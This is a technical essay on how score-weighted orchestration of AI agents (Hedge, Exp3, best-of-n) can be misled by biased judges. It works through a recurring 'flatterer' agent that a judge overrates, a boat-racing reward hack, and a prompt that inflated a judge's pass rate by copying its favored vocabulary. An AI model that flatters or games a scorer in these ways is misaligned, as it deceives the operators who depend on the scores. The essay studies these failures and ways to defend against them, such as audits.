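Their theorem, that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Suppose an answer that scores higher than a share u of all answers has a true value of 1 + u − 2u²⁰ + 10u¹⁰⁰⁰. Best-of-n then averages 1.41 for one sample, 1.48 for five, 1.03 for fifty and 1.84 for two hundred, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, that best-of-n's curve has no more turns than the list of true values in order of score. The same is true of Hedge, so an operator who knows roughly how the agents rank by true value can rule out some of the curves in advance. In the bug-fixing pool, the list is 0.60, 0.70, 0.50, which has one peak.

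Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for finding the threshold, called HedgeTune (the name refers to hedging a bet, not to the Hedge rule). It takes a sample of answers that have both a score and a true value, and solves for the setting at which a little more selection would no longer change average true value. For *soft* best-of-n, which picks among n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), this is the λ at which the covariance between true value and score is zero. That is the condition from Price's equation, so an operator could use it to decide when to stop Hedge. The procedure needs a source of true values. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model, and an orchestrator's operator could use an audit. The paper describes HedgeTune as a one-time calibration, but a pool whose agents or tasks change would need a new one.

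One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a scorer that was wrong only about the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower true value. When the scorer was wrong about the top 5%, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on preferences with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. With some of these models, true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and tuning recovered the peak. With others, the scores didn't match the true reward at any point, and the best setting was no selection.

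It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary scorers. Gui and colleagues show that it depends on the scorer's rarest, largest errors. If errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, more selection keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough, the top-scoring answer eventually becomes no better than a random one, and it can become worse than random if bad answers have the noisiest scores. They also examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public dataset from 2024. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. One reward model did best when choosing between two samples, and correctness was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. Three others reduced correctness from the second sample on, by up to 17 points.

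Moderate selection against an imperfect scorer is therefore often worthwhile. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be at producing answers that win pairwise comparisons, provided the scorer usually agrees with the true ranking of typical answers. A large n can still undo the benefit. They also give a variant that penalizes unlikely answers, and its guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

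### Why distance alone does not rank the danger

A system that moves fewer nats is not always safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: training a model's parameters, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. All three can exploit the same error. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favored, but precision at finding defects did not change.

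Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a scorer that gives the second one a point. Shifting the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the system 0.280 nats and lowers the average score error from 0.33 to 0.15. Shifting them to 33%, 40% and 27% moves it only 0.013 nats but raises the error to 0.40. Likewise, in the flatterer's pool, giving all the work to one honest agent moves the system the full 2.3 nats and removes the score error. Raising the flatterer's share from 10% to 23% moves it only 0.07 nats but more than doubles the error.

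Distance does set an upper limit on the damage. Wahi shows that if score errors lie in a range of width M, moving d nats changes the average error by at most M × √(d/2). In the flatterer's pool M is 0.25, so the limit after 200 rounds is 0.048, and the actual change is 0.033. The limit is useful only for small moves, because past 2 nats it exceeds M, and the average error can't change by more than M anyway. It therefore provides no information about a pool of ten that has settled on one agent.

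Wahi also computes an example with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates rare, poor outputs, best-of-n first raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10, while a tightly limited stand-in for prompt changes ends at 0.60. When the scorer overrates the most common output, the same limited method falls to 0.04, so a small optimization budget gave little protection against an error in scoring an output that was already common. Wahi presents this as a framework and reports no new experiments on language models. The paper lists model routing among the cases its three categories do not fully cover. A track-record orchestrator is closest to selection, but its selections carry over to the next task, as a trained model or a saved prompt does.

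### What enlarges the reach

The ln N ceiling assumes a fixed list of agents, one of which does the whole task. Several ordinary design choices go beyond that.

Using separate weights for each type of task increases the selection the system can apply over a batch of tasks. With N agents and M types, there are N^M ways to assign one agent to each type, or 10²⁰ for ten agents and twenty types. The ceiling on any single task is still 2.3 nats, but over a batch with one task of each type it is twenty times that, or 46 nats. Splitting the records by type also makes each one shorter. If each agent has 1,000 graded tasks in total, it has 50 per type, and luck inflates the winner's score on each type by about 0.10 when the agents are equally good, compared with 0.02 for a single record.

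An orchestrator might pick an agent by its record, ask it for ten answers and keep the one with the highest score. Wahi points out that the best-of-n bound is relative to whatever is currently writing the answers, and that the KL divergences of successive steps do not simply add up. But each step limits the factor by which a behavior can become more common, and these limits multiply. Choosing among ten agents and then among ten answers can make a behavior more common by a factor of up to 100, or 4.6 nats. The second step also reintroduces selection for lucky answers, which a track record alone would ignore.

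If an operator replaces the weakest agent in a pool of ten every week for two years, it will have tried 114 agents, and the winner's curse depends on that total rather than on the pool size. Short trials for newcomers make the curse worse. If a hundred equally good variants were each tried on 50 tasks, the best score would overstate that variant's quality by about 0.16. A new variant may also do something that none of the original agents ever did, and the probability of that behavior after selection can't be bounded by a multiple of its starting probability. When each new variant is an edited copy of the current winner, the operator is running an evolutionary search, with mutation as well as selection.

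*Votes and blended outputs.* A weighted vote on complete answers stays within the limit, since at least one agent must have proposed the winning answer, but voting on the parts of an answer can exceed it. Suppose three agents check a loan application. The first accepts both the income and the debts, and approves the loan. The second accepts only the income, the third accepts only the debts, and both reject the loan. A majority vote on each line accepts the income, accepts the debts and rejects the loan, which no agent would have written. A model that merges several drafts into one text can depart even further from what the agents proposed. For such systems, the operator has to measure the combined output, because the agents' records do not cover it.

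### Many variants, one published score

The best-documented case of testing many variants and keeping the winner comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that some companies could test unreleased models in private and publish only the results they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second.

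Singh and colleagues also tested this directly by submitting the same model twice under different names. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary line in the paper gives a gain of about 100 for ten variants.

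Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also noted, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. A gap of that size is ordinary, since intervals of about ±21 points imply that two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average. But this noise is enough to cause a winner's curse. With the same intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would start out roughly 20 points too high.

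Arena is right that new votes gradually remove this advantage, since the published model keeps competing. It said it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. An orchestrator can apply a similar rule by judging a newly promoted agent only on tasks it did after promotion.

Fresh votes don't correct a lasting bias. If voters like a style for reasons unrelated to answer quality, the next 2,000 voters will probably like it too. Llama 4 also had this problem. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

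## Turn the regret bound on scores into a bound on true value

Hedge comes with a guarantee. If N agents start with equal weights, the learning rate is η, and T rounds of scores all lie between 0 and 1, then

score regret ≤ ln N / η + η × T / 8

In the flatterer's pool, N is 10, η is 0.1 and T is 1,000, so the limit is 23.0 + 12.5 = 35.5. The orchestrator's total score can't trail any single agent's by more than 35.5 points, whatever the scores are. Over those rounds, the operator loses 110 points of true value compared with using one honest agent throughout. The scorer's errors account for the difference between the two figures.

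### Why the guarantee holds

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced Hedge and proved a bound of this kind. The version above appears in the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), and *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) gives a proof that fits on a page. With a constant learning rate, the proof is even shorter and tracks Z, the number Hedge divides the weights by in each round to make them sum to one.

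1. Multiply the Zs from all T rounds together. The product equals the average, over the N agents, of exp(η × total score). That average is at least 1/N times any one agent's term, so the logarithm of the product is at least η × (agent i's total score) − ln N.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, shows that ln Z in any round is at most η × (weighted average score) + η²/8. Over T rounds, the logarithm of the product is therefore at most η × (orchestrator's total score) + η² × T/8.
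3. Put the two inequalities together and divide by η.

These steps don't require the scores to be random, steady or fair. Freund and Schapire allow an adversary to choose each round's scores after seeing the weights. The guarantee still holds because it only compares the weighted total with the best agent's total. If the adversary gives every agent terrible scores, the best agent's total is terrible too.

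The steps don't use true value either. Freund and Schapire's example is a gambler who divides his bets among his friends according to how well they have been doing. His score is the money he wins, which is also what he wants, so the score has no error. The operator of a pool of agents has a judge's scores instead, and the proof would hold even if the judge chose them at random.

A learning rate of √(8 × ln N / T) gives the lowest limit, √(T × ln N / 2). This limit grows more slowly than T, so regret per round shrinks toward zero. An operator who doesn't know T in advance can lower the rate each round. Chernov's schedule, which sets the rate to √(4 × ln N / t) in round t, keeps score regret below √(T × ln N) at every T, which is 48 after 1,000 rounds.

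### Add the scorer's errors

True value is score minus score error. In any one round, agent i's lead over the orchestrator in true value is therefore

(score of i − error of i) − (weighted average score − weighted average error)

Regrouping the terms and adding up the rounds gives

true regret against i = score regret against i + Σ (weighted average error − error of i)

This identity holds for any sequence of weights. Hedge limits only the score regret. The sum that follows it, the error term, measures how much more the scorer overrates the orchestrator's mix of agents than it overrates agent i.

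Over 1,000 rounds in the flatterer's pool, score regret against an honest agent is −27.5, because the orchestrator outscores every honest agent. The judge overrates the flatterer by 0.25 and the flatterer does 55% of the work on average, so the error term is +137.7 and the total is 110.2.

| Rounds | Score regret against the flatterer | Hedge's limit | True regret against an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
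| 200 | 8.4 | 25.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 110.2 |
| 10,000 | 23.0 | 148.0 | 1,907.8 |

Score regret levels off at 23, well within the guarantee. True regret keeps growing, by 0.19 per round at round 1,000 and eventually by 0.2 per round, the full difference in true value between an honest agent and the flatterer.

Tuning the learning rate makes this worse. The rate with the best guarantee for 1,000 rounds is 0.136. Using it instead of 0.1 cuts score regret from 22.5 to 16.9 but raises true regret from 110 to 132, because weight shifts to the flatterer sooner.

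To get a guarantee about true value, an operator has to assume something about the errors in the scores. The useful assumptions range from harmless noise to a fixed total of false scores, and the resulting guarantees differ greatly in strength.

### Random errors

Suppose each score error averages zero for every agent, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Hedge sets its weights before it sees a round's scores, so the weights can't respond to that round's errors. The error term then averages zero, and expected true regret is at most 35.5, the original limit. For example, a judge that passes or fails each answer at random leaves this limit unchanged, provided each agent's pass rate equals its true value.

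Some random errors don't average zero but still leave the ranking of agents unchanged. *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (Resler and Mansour, 2018) studies right-or-wrong results that the scorer flips with probability p, and measures regret on the true results. An agent that is right a share v of the time passes with probability p + (1 − 2p) × v, so flipping shrinks every difference between agents by the same factor, 1 − 2p. On average, true regret is therefore score regret divided by that factor. If the judge flips one grade in five, the limit for the flatterer's pool size rises from 35.5 to 59. Resler and Mansour prove that no method can improve on this kind of dependence on p by more than a constant factor, and that Hedge achieves it without knowing p.

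The guarantee depends on p being the same for every agent. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and the judge flips 30% of its grades, perhaps because its answers are long and hard to check. Another is right 70% of the time, and the judge flips only 10% of its grades. Both pass 66% of the time, so the orchestrator can't tell them apart however many grades it collects. Resler and Mansour prove a similar result for flip rates that vary across agents and rounds. If the orchestrator can't see those rates, true regret can grow in proportion to T.

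If the learner can see the flip rates, it can ignore the least reliable grades. When flip rates are spread evenly between zero and one half, this reduces the growth of true regret to T^(2/3). A scorer that provides accurate uncertainty estimates can therefore be more useful than one that provides none.

### Small biases and shared ones

Suppose instead that the scorer has lasting biases, but its error on any agent is never larger than ε in a round. The weighted average error is then at most ε and agent i's error is at least −ε, so the error term is at most 2 × ε × T. If ε is 0.01, the error term is at most 20 points over 1,000 rounds, which raises the limit on true regret to 55.5.

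The factor of 2 is needed because the true loss per round can be nearly twice the scoring error. Take two agents with true values of 0.70 and 0.61, and a scorer that underrates the better one by 0.05 and overrates the other by 0.05. Their scores are 0.65 and 0.66, so Hedge gradually shifts its weight to the worse agent and ends up losing 0.09 a round, close to the maximum of 0.10. If the better agent had led by more than 0.10 in true value, it would still have scored higher, and true regret would have stopped growing. Small biases therefore cause lasting losses only among agents of similar quality, where choosing the wrong one loses little value per round.

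For the flatterer, ε is 0.25 and the added term is 500 points. The pool can't lose more than 200 points in 1,000 rounds even if the flatterer does everything, so the term is useless as a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considered assuming a small maximum error but rejected the assumption because every one of its examples violated it. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game got a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race and its true reward was zero.

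A bias that every agent shares cancels out of the error term, whatever its size. The bias can change from round to round, so a judge can be strict on Monday and lenient on Friday as long as it grades all ten agents on both days. But the bias no longer cancels when it pushes some scores past the end of the scale. On a scale that stops at 1, a judge that adds 0.3 to every score gives a 1 both to an answer worth 0.75 and to one worth 0.95.

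Orchestrators that average numerical forecasts can tolerate small errors in the feedback better than those that pick an agent. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) analyzes a modified form of Hedge for losses that curve upward, such as squared error. It measures regret on the true losses and finds that false feedback adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared errors. If a pool forecasts a number between 0 and 1 and the recorded outcome is always off by 0.05, the added term is 5 points over 1,000 rounds. Halving the error would cut this to a quarter. But the term still grows with the number of rounds, and the result doesn't apply to a pool whose agents write text or code.

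### A limited amount of false scoring

A scorer may be accurate most of the time but badly wrong for a while, because of a software fault or a group of users who submit false ratings. A *corruption budget*, C, limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any agent's score in each round. Errors of 0.25 for 200 rounds use 50 points of the budget, whether they affect one agent or all ten.

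Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, assume that the true results come from a fixed random process and that the best agent leads every other by at least Δ on average. An adversary then alters the scores that the orchestrator sees. Amir and colleagues measure regret on the average results before alteration, which correspond to true value here. They prove that expected true regret is at most a constant times

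ln N / Δ + C

The number of rounds does not appear in this limit. A version of Hedge whose learning rate falls as √(ln N / t) achieves it without being given Δ or C. If the operator knows Δ, a constant learning rate of Δ/2 is enough, and the limit is 4 × ln N / Δ + 4 × C. For ten agents and a lead of Δ = 0.10, the limit is 92 + 4C.

The proof first bounds the error term by 2C. It then uses a sharper form of the Hedge bound, in which the part that normally grows with T grows only while inferior agents still have weight. True regret also comes from the weight on inferior agents, and with a learning rate of Δ/2, that part of the bound is at most half the true regret. Amir and colleagues subtract that half from both sides, which leaves a bound on true regret that doesn't depend on T.

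Suppose an engineer repairs the flatterer's judge after 200 rounds, so that the flatterer's score drops from 0.75 to its true value of 0.50. The flatterer loses its 10-point lead over the next 50 rounds, and true regret settles at about 9 points. If the repair comes after 1,000 rounds, the flatterer keeps more than half the work for another 140 rounds, and true regret settles at about 139 points. Hedge's weights still reflect the false scores after the repair, so an operator who repairs a scorer should also correct the recorded scores or reset the weights.

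A programming choice that looks harmless matters here too. There are two ways to run Hedge with a falling learning rate:

- Recompute the weights each round from the agents' total scores, using the current rate.
- Keep the old weights and multiply them by the exponential of the latest score times the current rate.

With a constant rate, multiplying the current weights each round gives the same result as recomputing them from total scores. With a falling rate, the multiplying version permanently gives early scores more influence than later ones, and Amir and colleagues prove that its regret under corruption can be of order C/Δ instead of C. Suppose the scorer gives the best agent 0 and its only rival 1 in each of the first ten rounds, and the best agent then leads by 0.1 a round. The recomputing version takes 100 more rounds to put the best agent back in front, and the multiplying version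 takes nearly 800. In Amir and colleagues' simulations, the multiplying version did better than the recomputing version without corruption and much worse with it.

### Which regret a theorem limits

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves what looks like a much stronger result for the same falling-rate Hedge. Up to a constant factor, regret is at most

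ln N / Δ + √(C × ln N / Δ)

and no method can do better in general. For ten agents, a lead of 0.10 and a corruption budget of 1,000, this is about 175 before constants, whereas Amir and colleagues' formula gives 1,023.

But Ito measures regret on the results *after* corruption. The right definition depends on what went wrong. If an outage at a supplier makes one agent write bad answers for a day, its low scores are accurate, so the corrupted results are the true ones and Ito's square-root bound applies. If the judge breaks down while the agents work normally, the corrupted results are only scores, so Ito's theorem limits only score regret. Converting that into true regret adds up to 2C, which returns the bound to the form Amir and colleagues found. Ito points out that their bound can't be improved under their definition.

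Amir and colleagues show why using an example with two agents, one always right and one always wrong, and a scorer that gives both full marks for the first C rounds. Until the scores differ, no orchestrator can do better than guessing, which loses C/2 on average.

The square root therefore helps with unreliable agents but does little about unreliable scorers. Neither theorem helps much against the flatterer, because the judge always overrates it. That bias uses 250 points of budget in 1,000 rounds and 2,500 in 10,000, so C grows in proportion to T, and any bound that contains C grows too. These results also assume full feedback. With bandit feedback, comparable bounds grow with the number of agents, not just with its logarithm.

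### Two worlds with the same scores

No update rule can identify the flatterer from scores alone. For example, imagine two worlds in which the judge gives the flatterer 0.75 and each of the nine other agents 0.70 in every round.

- In the first, the judge is biased. The flatterer's true value is 0.50, and the other nine are the best agents.
- In the second, the judge is accurate. The supposed flatterer's true value is 0.75, and it is the best agent.

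An update rule computes weights from scores. The scores are the same in both worlds, so the weights are too, or their probabilities are if the rule makes random choices. Let F be the flatterer's share of the work, summed over T rounds. True regret is 0.20 × F if the judge is biased and 0.05 × (T − F) if it is accurate. If F is at least T/5, regret with the biased judge is at least 0.04 × T. If F is smaller, regret with the accurate judge is more than 0.04 × T. Every rule therefore loses at least 40 points per 1,000 rounds in one of the two worlds.

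| Rule, over 1,000 rounds | True regret if the judge is biased | True regret if the judge is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge with η = 0.1 | 110 | 22 |
| Equal weights throughout | 20 | 45 |
| A fifth of the work to the flatterer throughout | 40 | 40 |
| All the work to one of the other nine | 0 | 50 |

The rule with the smallest worst case always gives the flatterer a fifth of the work, whatever the scores are. Hedge does better if the judge is accurate and much worse if it is biased, so choosing Hedge is a sensible bet when the judge is good.

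Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for reinforcement learning. For any world, they construct a second world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. A learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. If nothing restricts the possible errors, every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

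Treating scores only as evidence about true value doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also examine a Bayesian learner that does this, in an easy environment where it knows that at most two of the states it can visit give false rewards. It can still do almost as badly as possible, because it can't find out which ones. With ten suspect states, it may settle permanently in one worth 0.1 while another is worth 1. An operator of the flatterer's pool could likewise start with a belief about which world is more likely, and might have good reasons for it. But both worlds would produce exactly the same scores, so no number of scores should change that belief.

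Such problems are called "hopeless" in the theory of *partial monitoring*, which studies decisions whose results the learner can't fully observe. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves that, apart from some degenerate cases, the best achievable regret in games with two outcomes is either zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, and it uses "hopeless" for the last class. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) gives a simple example, in which one of two actions is right in each round and the learner sees the same feedback whatever happens. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), hopeless games always contain actions that could each be the best but that the learner can't distinguish using the feedback, like the flatterer and its rivals.

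A hopeless game can become manageable if the learner gets an extra action that reveals the truth for a fee. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* describes a spam filter that can answer "don't know", pay a fee and receive informative feedback. For an orchestrator, the equivalent is an *audit*, which checks true value on a random sample of tasks without relying on the scorer. With such an action, regret need not grow faster than T^(2/3). Adding judges is a weaker remedy, since judges that all reward flattery would also give the same scores in both worlds.

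The audit can be small when the worlds differ this much. If people checked 100 of the flatterer's answers, they would expect about 50 to be right in one world and 75 in the other. Deciding by whether at least 63 were right would identify the correct world more than 99% of the time.

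## Allow for scores that cover only the agent used

A router that sends each question to one of ten agents normally gets one score back. To get the other nine scores, the operator would have to pay to run the other nine agents on a question that has already been answered. Hedge's guarantees assume a score for every agent on every question, but most deployed routers have bandit feedback, which means they get a score only for the agent they used. Bandit feedback changes how fast the weights move and what an operator can learn from the record.

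Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, point out that most routers train on logs containing every model's score on every prompt, which aren't available once the routers are in service. They trained a router called BaRP while hiding every score except the chosen model's. It averaged 73.6% on five familiar benchmarks, against 65.4% for the better of two routers trained on complete scores. This doesn't show that one score per prompt is as useful as a full set, because the routers also differed in design. BaRP also went through the same logs 100 times, so it could try different models on the same prompt, which a live router can't do.

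Even the score for the agent used is often missing. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, note that users may be unwilling to rate answers, or unable to when they can't check them. Their router sends each question to two models and asks the user which answer is better. This restores a direct comparison but requires a second call, and a user who can't check either answer may still pick the more flattering one.

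### Filling in the missing scores

Hedge needs a score for every agent in every round. Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced as a variant of Hedge, estimates the missing ones. One round goes like this:

1. Pick an agent at random, using the weights as probabilities.
2. Divide its score by the probability it had of being picked. The result is its estimated score for the round. Every other agent gets an estimate of 0.
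3. Update all the weights as Hedge would, with the estimates in place of scores.

Suppose each agent in the flatterer's pool has a tenth of the weight, and the orchestrator picks an honest one. It scores 0.70, so its estimate is 7.0. That is far too high for this round, but the same agent gets a 0 in the nine rounds out of ten when the orchestrator picks someone else. If pᵢ is the probability of picking agent i, the estimate averages

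pᵢ × (sᵢ / pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = sᵢ

The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning right on average, for any probability above zero. The smaller the probability, the rarer and larger the nonzero estimates become. For an agent that always scores 0.70:

| Agent's share of the work | Estimate when picked | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 70 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 22.1 |

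The flatterer's lead over an honest agent is only 0.05 per round. If all ten shares stayed equal for 1,000 rounds, its estimated lead would average 50 points with a standard deviation of about 103, so an honest agent would often appear ahead.

Auer and colleagues limit the estimates by assigning a fraction γ of the tasks to agents picked uniformly at random. With ten agents and γ = 0.1, no agent's probability falls below 1%, so no estimate exceeds 100. The random picks also let the orchestrator notice an agent that starts badly and improves later.

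Another remedy reduces the noise in the estimates while keeping their average correct. For every agent whose share is above a small threshold, *Tsallis-INF* (2018) subtracts one half from the result before dividing and adds it back afterward. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation of the flatterer's estimated lead from 103 to 32.

### What the missing scores cost

With the best learning rate for ten agents and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's score regret is at most about 34. For Exp3 the limit is √(2 × T × N × ln N), or about 215, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). Auer and colleagues' original constant gives about 399. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), seeing one score instead of all of them raises the limit by a factor of √N, which is 3.2 here. The remaining factor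 of 2 between 34 and 215 comes from a cruder inequality, which the proof needs because the estimates can be much larger than 1. Better algorithms can't avoid most of the increase, since Auer and colleagues prove that every method must sometimes have regret proportional to √(N × T).

In the flatterer's pool, Exp3's limit of 215 after 1,000 rounds is too loose to show that the orchestrator has learned anything, because an orchestrator that kept the weights equal would trail the flatterer's total score by only 45. Hedge's guarantee rules out such an orchestrator after about 570 rounds, and Exp3's after about 22,700.

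The limit of 215 also holds only on average over the orchestrator's random picks. *Explore no more* (2015) explains that plain Exp3's estimates fluctuate too much to guarantee a similar limit with high probability in a single run, and gives modified estimates that make such a guarantee possible.

### Early bad luck can be permanent

Many orchestrators skip the random picks and send each task to the agent with the highest average score so far. Suppose a pool has two agents, a careful one that passes 70% of its tasks and an ordinary one that passes 60%. Each gets one trial task. There is a 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% chance that the careful agent fails and the ordinary one passes, which makes their averages 0 and 1.

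The ordinary agent now gets all the work. Its average falls with each failure but never reaches 0. With a moving average like *ORCH*'s and α = 0.2, for example, each failure multiplies it by 0.8. The careful agent stays at 0 because it never gets another task, and the operator loses 0.10 per task indefinitely. Under full feedback, the careful agent's average would recover within a few tasks. Bandit feedback corrects a beginner's average if the agent is overrated, because it keeps getting tasks, but not if it is underrated.

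A longer trial makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that regret grows in proportion to T when a trial period of any fixed length is followed by always choosing the leader. If each agent in the example had ten trial tasks, the careful one would still pass five or fewer 15% of the time.

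Exploration prevents lock-in but lowers expected performance on every task, whereas lock-in lowers performance only in unlucky runs. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues that the better choice over a limited run depends on how likely the unlucky runs are and how much they lose. Its method still follows the leader but is slower to abandon an agent. In the two-agent example, exploration is the better choice. Giving a tenth of the tasks to a randomly chosen agent loses about 5 points per 1,000 tasks, while lock-in loses 100 points in at least 18% of runs.

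*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that following the leader is safe when an inferior agent's average score, once known, is enough to show that the agent is inferior. For example, an operator who already knew that one of the two agents passes 70% of its tasks could see that a leader whose average stayed at 60% was the inferior one.

### Easier tasks make a better record

Track records can mislead even when every agent has thousands of scores, because the agents may have worked on different tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the router sends the favored agent 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, with the rest going to another agent.

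| Agent | Passes, easy tasks | Passes, hard tasks | Easy share of its work | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Rival | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0.58 |

The rival is better at both kinds of task, but its record is 14 points lower. If agents with good records also get easier tasks, the favorite will keep its lead.

This can happen without anyone intending it. In the cascades that Chiang and colleagues describe, a cheap model tries each question first, and the system uses a more expensive one only if the first answer seems unlikely to satisfy the user. The expensive model therefore gets mostly hard questions, and comparing the two models' average scores would make it look worse than it is.

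Exp3's division also solves this problem, provided the router records the probability it used for each task. Dividing the favorite's results by 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, then averaging over all tasks, gives 0.60, and the same calculation gives the rival 0.70. But if the router always sends hard tasks to the rival, the favorite's probability on those tasks is zero, and no calculation can recover how it would have scored on them. An operator who wants comparable records has to give each agent some chance of getting every task.

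### Slower exploitation that is harder to see

These corrections recover the scores the judge would have given, including its mistakes. The flatterer's estimates average 0.75, even though its true value is 0.50.

Partial feedback slows the damage. The best learning rate for 1,000 rounds is 0.021 for Exp3, compared with 0.136 for Hedge, because Exp3's noisier estimates require smaller steps. If every estimate equaled its average, the flatterer would have 25% of the work after 1,000 rounds with Exp3 versus 99% with Hedge, and true regret would be about 33 points instead of 132. Real Exp3 runs would vary widely around these figures, but the flatterer would still eventually get most of the work.

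The operator also loses the evidence that could expose the flatterer, because when the flatterer is used, bandit feedback records only its answer and a good grade. Full feedback records ten answers to every question, so someone can look for questions on which the flatterer outscored nine agents that agreed on a different answer.

The shortage gets worse as the flatterer gains weight. Once it has 94% of the work, each honest agent handles about one task in 150, so collecting 100 answers from every honest agent for an audit would take around 15,000 tasks. The operator could instead run old tasks through the other agents, but this costs money and assumes that agents behave the same whether or not they expect the answer to affect their selection. Bandit feedback gives an operator more time to catch a biased judge, but the operator can do so only by running audits or repeating tasks.

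### Falsified scores

Scores can also be wrong because someone falsifies them. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies this problem, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. It shows that a small amount of well-placed falsification can mislead some standard bandit rules. It also gives a rule whose losses grow in proportion to the corruption budget C, even if the operator doesn't know C. The rule runs several learners side by side, some quick and some slow. The slow ones handle few tasks, so they receive only a small part of the falsified scores, and they can override the quick ones.

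Later work reduced the loss from each point of corruption. Suppose the best of ten agents has a true value 0.10 higher than each of the others, and the corruption budget is 50 points, the amount the flatterer's judge uses in 200 rounds. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes matter.

| Result | Regret added by corruption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | N × C × (sum of 1/lead) | 45,000 |
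| Gupta and colleagues | N × C | 500 |
| Hu and Chen | C | 50 |

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) divides the run into periods of increasing length. In each period, an agent gets fewer tasks the further behind it was in the previous one, but it always gets some. The rule uses only the previous period's scores, so old falsifications lose their influence. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the lengths of the periods in advance, so false scores can't stretch them. It also removes the factor N. According to the paper, *Tsallis-INF* had already achieved the same dependence on C with slightly smaller logarithms, but the new method takes less computation and is easier to run in batches.

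Gupta and colleagues measure regret on the results before falsification, as do Hu and Chen, so both papers' limits apply to true regret. Lykouris and colleagues measure it on the falsified scores, and converting their limit to true regret adds at most 2C. Hu and Chen cite a lower bound on true regret that also grows in proportion to C, so no later rule can improve much on their rule's dependence on C. The guarantees matter mainly for long runs, because a pool with leads of 0.10 can lose at most 100 points in 1,000 tasks. As with full feedback, the guarantees offer no protection from a judge that never stops overrating the flatterer.

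They also assume that whoever alters a score does so before learning which agent the orchestrator will pick. A user who submits a false rating after seeing which model answered can do more damage. Wang, Zuo and colleagues prove in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that in this case the added regret is of order N × C even if the operator knows the budget. The regret bound for their unknown-budget rule includes a term that grows with C².

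### How current routers deal with the gap

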